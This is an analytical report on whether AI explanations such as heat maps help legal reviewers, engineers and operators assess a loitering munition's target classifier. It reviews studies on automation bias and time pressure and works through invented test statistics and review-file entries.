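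Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether the AAR/AI procedure helps people find flaws in an agent's reasoning. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI, and randomly assigned 33 of them to use the procedure. Everyone watched the same agent lose a game based on StarCraft II and saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered and what it predicted would happen after each.

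The explanation contained ten flaws, five at each of two points in the game. One flaw was a prediction that the enemy would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy had only one building for making them, which could make only one per round. Participants had 10 to 40 minutes for each point to mark anything in the diagram that looked wrong and describe the problem.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
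|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten flaws found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real flaws | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues say that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find a given flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The share of flaws found, with partial credit for incomplete answers, was about three times as high.

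The group without the procedure missed 92 percent of the flaws, which shows how little a faithful explanation can help by itself. The diagram came directly from the search that the agent used to choose its moves, and every flaw was visible in it. The participants also knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to look for problems.

The experiment has limits. People using the procedure also spent more time on the task, which may account for some of their advantage. The researchers had exaggerated some of the flaws because pilot participants rarely noticed them at their natural size. Every participant had an explanation, so the experiment measured the value of the procedure but not of the diagram. A diagram of planned moves is also much easier to criticise than a heat map, because a player can check the moves against the rules of the game.

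A reviewer's engineers could still use most of the procedure on the loitering munition. Before seeing the classifier's output for a photograph, each engineer would write down the correct label and predict which label the classifier will give and which part of the picture it will rely on. The engineer would then look at the actual label and the heat map, write an explanation for any difference from the prediction, and name a test that could disprove it. Dodge and colleagues think that predicting first made their participants second-guess the agent instead of going along with it, although they did not test that step separately.

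### The wolf and the husky

The best-known experiment on finding a shortcut is in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labeled new photographs "wolf" whenever they had snow or a light background at the bottom.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten of its answers. Eight were right. The other two labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's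 explanations and answered again.

The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Based on these figures, at least one student noticed the snow and still trusted the classifier.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The classifier relied on one obvious cue, the snow, and nearly half the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so a student who became suspicious of every model would have done as well as one who understood this one. Explanations helped much less in the planted-shortcut tests by Adebayo and colleagues, where nobody had warned the participants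 about the shortcut.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to a reviewer's work. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version of their program for sorting messages about atheism and Christianity, after removing many of the misleading words from its training data. Anyone who tested the two versions only on held-back messages would have chosen the worse one. The original scored 94.0 percent on those messages and the cleaned version 88.6 percent, but on web pages about the same subjects, the original scored 57.3 percent and the cleaned version 69.0 percent.

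Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, 100 for each version of the experiment, and showed them both programs' explanations side by side for a few messages. Most picked the program that did better on the web pages, though they had no expertise in machine learning. More people picked correctly when software chose messages that covered many different important words than when it chose messages at random.

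A reviewer normally has only one classifier, but could ask the supplier to train a second on photographs in which military vehicles also stand on paved roads. Comparing the two classifiers' heat maps would probably be easier than judging one classifier's alone, because the reviewer would not need to know in advance what a good heat map looks like. Here too, the reviewer should choose the photographs.

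### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

In these experiments, people judged a model as a whole. More often, researchers give people a series of cases, each with an AI's advice, and measure whether explanations improve their answers.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports one of the more careful experiments of this kind. Participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84 percent of the time, close to people's accuracy without help. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME was used to highlight the words that supported the answer, and for the law school questions, the explanation was a short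 written argument.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and people who also saw highlighted words were right 88 percent of the time. The difference was not significant on this task or the other two. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. This helped them when the AI was right, but made them do worse on the beer reviews and the law school questions when it was wrong.

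Replacing the software's highlights with ones chosen by a person made no significant difference. The researchers also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Part of the difficulty was that they also had to spot the cases in which the AI was confident and wrong.

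The participants were crowdworkers who read text, not images, and spent around 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a law school question. A weapons reviewer has far more time. But a highlighted turret seems likely to have the same effect as a highlighted phrase, because both give the reader a reason to agree and no reason to doubt.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. If so, explanations should help when they make checking much easier. They tested this with mazes in which an AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In the explanation condition, the software also highlighted the path to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

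The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. This is one measure of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the path made no notable difference on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate. Another experiment used medium mazes and described the path in words ("left, up, right, up"). Following these directions is nearly as much work as solving the maze, and they did not reduce overreliance.

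The researchers simulated the AI and its explanations, and made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. With real explanations, a wrong answer may not come with one. The guaranteed mistakes probably explain much of the difference from the beer review results. A path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, but a negative review can contain a few positive words.

Explanations of a targeting model can help people find errors or hide them. If the model mistakes a farm truck for a target, a heat map that highlights the dirt track under the truck makes the mistake obvious, but one that highlights the truck itself could hide a reliance on olive paint. A list of concepts with a marked location for each would be easier to check, because an engineer could look at the marked spot to see whether it shows, for example, a gun barrel.

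### A hundred experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks.

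Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to either comparison. They suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations and more to whether people or the AI are better at the task and how the work is divided.

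On average, the combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people alone did better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone did better than people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In one study they cite, people were right about 81 percent of bird pictures and the AI about 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

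The near-zero average effect is evidence against expecting a lawyer with a heat map to catch errors in a classifier that recognises vehicles better than the lawyer does. It is weaker evidence against explanations in general, because results varied greatly between experiments and the average could include explanations that helped a lot and others that did harm. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* also reports inconsistent findings, with improvements in some studies and negligible or negative effects in others.

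More importantly, these experiments mostly measured whether people gave the right answer in each case. A reviewer already knows the right answers because the test photographs are labelled, and wants to know what the model's mistakes have in common and where it will make more. An explanation might help with that even if it is useless for deciding whether one blurry shape is a tank, but the meta-analysis cannot show whether it does.

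### Trained analysts

Few experiments have involved people whose work resembles a reviewer's. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports one in which intelligence analysts had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Before training, the analysts were about as accurate as members of the public in earlier research. Training raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 to 15.4).

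Most of the gain came from real photographs, which the analysts wrongly called fake 14.2 points less often. They improved by 4 points on AI-generated images, but the interval ran from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 13.8, so the training may not have helped with those. The researchers think that seeing many examples taught the analysts more about what image generators do badly and how ordinary compression or editing can make a real photograph look odd.

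The analysts saw no explanations of a model's individual outputs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about heat maps. It suggests that professional experience with images is no substitute for studying a particular system's failures. An image analyst who knows tanks well might still need to look at several hundred of the munition classifier's mistakes before they could predict the next one.

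Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied how the severity and timing of a classifier's errors affected 364 people's trust in it, in military security and in social media moderation. Their study is closer to the military setting but less directly about explanations. Trust also differs from the ability to find errors, since a reviewer could lose trust in the munition's classifier after one shocking mistake without learning what caused it.

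No published experiment appears to have tested explanations on weapons reviewers. There is also little direct evidence about engineers who examine image classifiers for a living. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues note that people often present explanation methods as obvious tools for finding bugs in such classifiers, but that it is poorly understood which explanations help with which step.

### What reviewers can do differently

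Reviewers work under better conditions than most of these participants did. They may have weeks, and they can consult experts and compare hundreds of cases. False alarms also matter less, because reviewers can test a suspicion before acting on it. In the Oregon State experiment, more than four out of five problem reports were wrong even with the procedure. An operator who was wrong that often would be useless, but an engineer who suspects that long shadows confuse the classifier can test it on photographs of trucks taken at dawn.

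Missed flaws are more serious, because nobody tests for a flaw that nobody suspects. If each engineer independently finds 23 percent of the flaws, five engineers would together find about 73 percent (1 − 0.77⁵). At the 8 percent found without the procedure, five would find about 34 percent. Both figures are probably too high, since some flaws are hard for everyone to find. In the experiment, one of the ten flaws was missed by everyone in the group without the procedure. Even so, several people working separately should find more flaws than one person would, or than a committee looking at the same heat map. If they report no flaws, the reviewer should not treat that as evidence that the classifier is sound.

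Engineers can use explanations to propose weaknesses, testers can check these weaknesses on new photographs, and the lawyer can decide what the confirmed weaknesses mean for the conditions of use. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected had assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those experiments, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the result was not statistically significant, so the case for dividing the work this way rests mostly on common sense.

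A defence ministry could fill some of the gap in the evidence by running an experiment with its own staff. Suppose twelve engineers (all the numbers here are invented) study the same 200 photographs, with the correct labels and the classifier's labels, for the same number of days and with the same written procedure. Six of them also get the supplier's heat maps. Each group lists the conditions in which it expects the classifier to fail, and testers then photograph vehicles in every condition on either list.

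If the group with heat maps lists 20 conditions and the testers confirm eight, while the other group lists 12 and the testers confirm seven, the group with maps has found one more real weakness and followed seven more false leads. With groups this small, a difference of one could easily be chance, and the reviewer would have no good reason to give the maps much weight. If the testers confirmed eight and two instead, the engineers would have more reason to spend time on the maps. The ministry has to run this comparison before it circulates the supplier's file, because engineers who have already seen the heat maps cannot join the group that works without them.

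## Giving explanations to commanders under time pressure

Engineers can study the munition's heat maps for days, but the people who use the munition have much less time. They could receive an explanation during training and planning, in the seconds or minutes before a strike, or in the inquiry afterwards.

### Before, during and after an attack

Before a mission, a commander can still decide whether to use the munition, where and for how long it will circle, and whether an operator must watch it. For these decisions, the commander needs a summary of how the classifier generally behaves, such as "it often mistakes farm trucks on dirt tracks for military vehicles". A heat map of one photograph is little help, but engineers can produce a summary from hundreds of tests and explanations.

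Once the munition is circling, its operator can only decide whether to cancel a strike. Suppose the munition waits 12 seconds (an invented figure) between labelling a vehicle and diving at it. An explanation then has to be about that vehicle, and the operator has to read it while watching the video. A heat map or a short list of detected features might be quick enough. If the data link fails, or the commander sent the munition out to operate alone, nobody can cancel the strike, so a heat map would make no difference even if the software computed one.

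Investigators may have weeks, so they can use slow methods such as editing the saved images or patching activations. They also need a record of what the operator's screen displayed. A heat map the operator saw may help explain why they let the strike go ahead, even if the map did not accurately show what the model relied on.

### Experiments with a time limit

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for treating it. An AI recommended a medicine and explained its choice in one line by naming an intermediate symptom that pointed to that medicine. It recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

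In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the advice along with the puzzle, and others had to give their own answer first. Half worked with an on-screen clock that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when time ran out. Overreliance here includes following second-best recommendations as well as wrong ones.

| Condition | Accuracy, no clock / clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock / clock | Overreliance, no clock / clock |
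|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice shown at once | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 0.36 / 0.44 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice immediately followed most of its bad recommendations, even though each came with an explanation they could check against the rules. People who gave their own answer before seeing the advice followed fewer bad recommendations but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. The two groups had similar overall accuracy, and both did far better than people without any AI. For a weapon, overall accuracy can be misleading because it treats wrongly cancelling a strike on a tank and wrongly approving one on a farm truck as equal errors.

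An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. It applied time pressure in some five-minute blocks and not in others, and the increase in overreliance was not significant. People who had worked under time pressure kept much the same habits after it was lifted, so operators who train only at combat speed might also hurry when they have time to spare.

Swaroop and colleagues did not test advice without an explanation, so their results cannot show whether the explanations increased or reduced overreliance. They cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. A hurried person seems to keep whichever answer came first, so an operator's reliance on the AI's label probably depends on whether they see it before or after the video.

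*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a pathology task. Average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, and people who were more confident in their own judgement relied on it less.

### Explanations that people barely read

People may skip explanations even without a time limit. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8 percent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

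The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those tested missed it. This was a harsh test because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. An operator who mistakes a farm truck for an army truck, and then sees the AI label it "military", is therefore likely to give the explanation less attention than if the AI had disagreed, although the explanation matters most when both are wrong.

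When the AI disagreed with people, explanations in full sentences often persuaded them to switch to its answer, even when it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, 77 percent switched when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations written by language models changed how much people relied on the AI without improving overall accuracy. People were best at telling good advice from bad when they saw only the prediction.

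Experiments on managing uninhabited vehicles are more encouraging. In one common version, people use a map and a computer's recommendation to choose which of two vehicles should carry out a mission. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and perceived less workload when the display was more transparent, meaning that it revealed more about how the automation works or why it gives its advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier studies, describes experiments in which transparency helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

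The difference is probably due to what people could check. They can see a vehicle's route on a map, much as they could see the wall in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but a heat map over a truck usually gives them nothing comparable to check.

More information does not always improve decisions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues) found that additional information helped only when it came with a recommendation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues), operators could choose how much information to see, but they were no more accurate than with a fixed setting. Designers would therefore do better to test one good display than to give operators a choice of explanations.

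### Automation bias in security tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as tail shape, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion and could change their minds.

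The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. People changed their answer 23 percent of the time, more often on the harder pictures and slightly more often when the adviser was described as well tested. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

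Changing an answer is not always a mistake, so these rates do not measure automation bias directly. The adviser gave no reasons, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. But the people who had done best during practice were less likely to change their answers on an AI's advice, which suggests that skill at the task offers some protection against automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public,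 after adjusting for factors such as practice scores.

This is good news for armies, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, had more experience with AI than the public, and took the survey three years later. They were also no better than the public at accepting correct advice. In both groups, people failed to switch to a correct suggestion much more often than they switched to a wrong one, although some may just have been sure of their first answer.

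Other experiments simulated decisions about whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot gave people random feedback on whether they had identified enemies correctly, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percent in two experiments. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian." *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that automatic cues did not help participants detect undersea threats when they were alert, and that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

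### What is known of checking in practice

The best-known account of how long officers spend checking an AI's targets concerns the Israeli system Lavender. +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published the account in April 2024 and shared it with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). Officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or examine the intelligence behind the choice. Common Dreams quotes another source, B., who spoke of checking "for just a few seconds".

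The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the computer's information is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The newspaper also repeats +972's figure of a 10 percent error rate. In a footnote citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say they think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. The +972 account relies on unnamed sources, and a footnote is not enough to refute it, so the length of the checks remains uncertain.

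Even if the 20-second figure is right, it cannot show whether explanations would have helped, because that would require a comparison with officers who had them. If officers did not have to check the machine's reasons, even an excellent explanation could have gone unread. More time might not have been enough either. Spillner and colleagues' participants had no time limit, and their median time for a final decision was 5.9 seconds.

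The United States has also used AI to speed up targeting. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report that, in the war against Iran, Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days to obtain. They add that such tools were key to US forces' ability to attack thousands of targets in a short period. In earlier work with Maven, an Army corps used 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

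These figures measure the speed of the whole process, not how long anyone looked at each recommendation. Saving hours on gathering information could leave a commander more time to examine each target. It could also give each person more targets to approve, and an explanation for every one would add to their workload.

### Wood's case for training over explanations

The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are mainly useful to engineers, who can use them to develop a system or find out why it went wrong. People in combat mostly need to predict what the system will do. They can learn to do this by training closely with it, even if nobody can explain its reasoning.

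Wood argues that an explanation has no value while a weapon is operating without supervision, because nobody is there to read it. Wood also doubts that explanations given in advance would help, since nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter. A list of everything that might influence it would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave things out.

Wood is more cautious about supervised weapons, but sees a dilemma there too. A brief explanation may omit the factor that causes an error, while a full one takes too long to read and may require an engineer's knowledge to understand. Explanations could also mislead commanders into thinking that anyone can operate the system, or that an explainable weapon is automatically safe.

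Wood would rather have dedicated "handlers", like those who work with military dogs. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, Buddy, and knows which one means Buddy has found food. A stranger could read a description of each and still not recognise them, because "faster" sniffing means little to someone who does not know Buddy's normal speed.

The comparison works less well for the loitering munition. A dog handler gets to know one animal over years, while a munition destroys itself when it strikes. Operators can still practise with recorded video or unarmed flights, and what they learn about one munition applies to all those running the same software. But a software update could change how all of them behave and make the operators' experience out of date without their knowing it.

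Wood's other main example is the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between the crew and its combat system, not a lack of explanations. The legal scholar Mitt Regan broadly agrees, but adds that people had identified flaws in the system's interface earlier and not corrected them (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War*, 2026). So the case also supports finding weaknesses early and fixing them or warning the crew.

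### Whether reasons help a team learn

Wood concedes that knowing why a system makes its choices might help combatants learn its "dos and don'ts" more quickly. This concession matters more than Wood allows, because some failures are too rare to learn from experience. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the munition's classifier mistakes a farm truck for a target in 2 percent of training flights. An operator would need 149 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95), and seeing one mistake would not reveal its cause.

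An instructor could instead tell the operator on the first day that the classifier relies partly on dirt tracks. The operator could then expect errors on a dry riverbed or a building site, even if no training flight had passed over one. An operator who had only seen the classifier make the mistake might blame the truck's colour or the time of day. The instructor's statement has to be true, because if the classifier actually relied on olive paint, the operator would watch the wrong trucks.

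There is little evidence for this reply. In the tank-game experiment by Dodge and colleagues, people did not get better at predicting the agent with practice, whether or not they saw explanations. This is slight evidence against both explanations and Wood's faith in familiarity, although the session was short and the players were not soldiers. A fair test would give two groups of operators the same hours of training, tell only one group why the classifier fails, and compare how many wrong strikes each group cancels over unfamiliar terrain.

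Even if the reply is right, most of Wood's argument still holds. In this example, the training that Wood recommends teaches the operator about a weakness that engineers have already confirmed, and the operator never reads a heat map. Wood's objection that advance explanations would be too long is also much weaker, because a lesson about one confirmed weakness can leave out everything else that influences the classifier.

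### Simpler aids

A confidence score takes less time to read than any explanation. It is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that it matches how often the model is right:

P(military | score = s) = s

Of all the vehicles that score 0.9, 90 percent should be military. A score that meets this standard in tests can fail it in use if the mix of vehicles is different. If the developer's test set had equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, about 97 percent of the vehicles that the munition's classifier labelled "military" would be military. In the earlier example, where only 20 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the figure would be about 40 percent. An operator who saw "97%" on the screen would be badly misled, even though the classifier's error rates had not changed.

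*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 72 people whose trust rose with the AI's displayed confidence. But displaying confidence does not necessarily improve decisions. In the uninhabited-vehicle experiment, it did not make people's use of the automation more accurate, whereas transparency did. The reviewer should therefore ask for calibration figures from places like those where commanders will use the weapon, and for evidence that operators make fewer mistakes when they see the confidence score.

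Software can also warn that an image is unlike the training data. One way is to compare the network's activations for the new image with those for the training photographs, and to warn if even the nearest ones are too far away. This could catch snow, smoke or a type of vehicle that the developer never photographed. It would probably miss the farm truck on a dirt track, because the training data had plenty of dirt tracks. Operators would also learn to ignore real warnings if false ones were frequent.

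Commanders apply stated limits of use before launch, so they don't need to read them during an attack. A card might read "Do not use over unpaved roads or in snow". The West Point experiment suggests that even one line about a system can affect behaviour. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. But the researchers had assigned these descriptions at random, so they carried no information about whether the advice was right. A false assurance on the card could therefore influence a commander as much as a true one.

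Limits also fail when conditions change during a flight, for example when a paved road turns to dirt at the edge of a village. The developer could program the munition not to strike outside an area the commander has checked. For a supervised munition, the commander could add a rule: "Cancel any strike on a vehicle on a dirt track unless you can see a mounted weapon." Testers could measure how often operators manage to apply that rule in 12 seconds.

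## Weighing explanations with test results

A limit such as "Do not use over unpaved roads" needs evidence that another official can check. By the end of a review, the evidence about the loitering munition might include test scores, heat maps, checks on those maps and the opinions of several engineers, and some of it will probably conflict. The reviewer can keep it in order by giving each claim about the model its own page in the review file, with six entries:

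- Claim: a statement about the model that could turn out to be false, along with the result that would lead the reviewer to reject it.
- Test evidence: what the model did, in how many independent cases and under which conditions.
- Explanation: the proposed reason for the model's behaviour, and the method that produced it.
- Check on the explanation: evidence that the method is faithful to this particular model.
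- Remaining doubt: whatever nobody has tested or been able to examine.
- Condition of use: the limit on the weapon that follows from the other entries.

This layout would suit the procedure in Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews, though Article 36 does not require it. Colonel Damian Copeland, who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, describes the guide in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Part I covers definitions and responsibilities, and Part II covers the traditional review of whether international law forbids the weapon or its normal effects. Traditional reviews do not normally cover distinction, proportionality and precautions in particular attacks, because commanders are responsible for those.

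Part III adds a "functional review" for weapons whose software takes over part of the targeting. In Copeland's outline, the reviewer identifies the rules that govern the function, the standard of compliance and the operational context, then obtains performance data and analyses the legal risk. The reviewer also decides how much human control the weapon needs, confirms who is responsible, and looks for problems of reliability, predictability and explainability that create legal risk. On this approach, a poor explanation is one risk among several. The reviewer would record more remaining doubt because of it, and a stricter condition of use might make up for it.

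### What error-free trials can show

Suppose the developer has improved the munition's classifier since the tests in which it mislabelled 3 percent of civilian vehicles. (All figures about the munition in this section are invented.) The developer reports that the new version correctly labelled all 3,000 civilian vehicles in tests on paved roads near the training ground.

A perfect score does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

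(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, a run of 3,000 trials without an error would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n after n trials without an error. A reviewer can also use the rule to work out how many trials to ask for. To show that the error rate is below 1 percent, for example, the developer needs about 300 trials without an error.

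The trials have to be independent. If the developer filmed only 30 vehicles and counted 100 video frames of each as separate trials, the frames of any one vehicle would be nearly identical, so the reviewer should treat the result as 30 trials. That puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 10 percent. The result would mean even less if the developer had retrained the classifier on the same footage until the errors disappeared.

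Results from even 3,000 independent trials apply only to conditions like those sampled. All the test vehicles were on paved roads, so a classifier that labelled every vehicle on a dirt track "military" could have achieved the same perfect score.

### Choosing what to test next

Nobody can run 3,000 trials in every condition, so the reviewer has to choose which conditions to test that thoroughly. Six kinds of ground, five kinds of weather, four times of day and three altitudes make 360 combinations, which would require more than a million trials.

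Copeland recommends testing targeting functions in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. Such tests may show that a weapon can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a collection of such scenarios, the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). Its stated purposes include supporting national legal reviews and examining technical requirements. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, the compendium contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with detailed legal questions but no answers.

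A reviewer could take a scenario in which a munition searches for vehicles near a village and turn it into a list of things to photograph, such as farm trucks, ambulances, dirt tracks and evening shadows. But the writers of a general scenario know nothing about the classifier under review. They might include a dirt track only as scenery, and the testers might then vary the weather but not the track.

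An explanation can fill this gap because it comes from the model under review. A wrong explanation does little harm when the reviewer uses it only to choose tests. If a heat map wrongly suggests that the classifier relies on dirt, the reviewer wastes a few hundred test images. But accepting a wrong heat map as proof that the classifier ignores dirt could lead to strikes on farm trucks.

### Exchanging the backgrounds

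The engineers calculate Shapley values for 300 photographs, as they did earlier for one. On average, the background accounts for 35 percent of the rise in the "military" score. The reviewer suspects that the classifier relies on dirt tracks and orders an exchange test. The reviewer has decided beforehand that an error rate clearly above 2 percent would lead them to reject the claim that the ground does not matter.

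The ministry's own engineers choose photographs of 400 different civilian vehicles on paved roads, all of which the classifier labels correctly. They replace each road with a dirt track and run the classifier again. It labels 60 of the 400 vehicles "military", an error rate of 15 percent. The usual approximate 95 percent interval is:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.15 ± 0.035

The error rate for images like these is therefore probably between 11.5 and 18.5 percent, far above the reviewer's limit.

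The editing could have caused some of the errors, for example by leaving unnatural edges around the vehicles. As a control, the engineers put the same 400 vehicles on different paved roads, and the classifier mislabels four. They also fly the camera over 100 real farm trucks on dirt tracks, and the classifier mislabels 13. So editing explains very little of the 15 percent, and the problem also occurs in real scenes.

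The reviewer should keep the results for dirt and paving separate. The developer might prefer to combine them and report 60 errors in 3,400 trials, or 1.8 percent. That figure would describe a place where about one civilian vehicle in nine is on dirt, a proportion that depends only on how many images each side happened to test. In a village where 300 civilian vehicles pass on dirt tracks, the classifier would wrongly mark about 45 of them for attack.

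The 2 percent limit also needs a justification, because IHL does not specify an acceptable error rate. Reviewers could show the 400 edited images to trained operators without the classifier's labels. If the operators mislabel eight, the classifier's error rate is more than seven times theirs. Matching the operators' error rate might still not be enough for approval, since hundreds of identical munitions could make the same mistake.

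The page for this claim might now look like this:

| Entry | Loitering munition (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ground under a civilian vehicle does not lead the classifier to label it "military". Reject if the error rate is clearly above 2 percent. |
| Test evidence | Paved roads near the training ground: 0 errors in 3,000. Edited onto dirt: 60 in 400. Edited onto other paved roads: 4 in 400. Real dirt tracks: 13 in 100. |
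| Explanation | Shapley values for 300 photographs; the background has an average share of 35 percent. |
| Check on the explanation | The attributions changed when engineers randomised the weights. The method found a planted background shortcut in 16 of 20 classifiers and raised a false alarm on 6 of 20 clean ones. |
| Remaining doubt | No tests on snow, riverbeds or building sites. Nobody knows which property of the dirt matters. |
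| Condition of use | No strikes on vehicles off paved roads. |

### Four possible decisions

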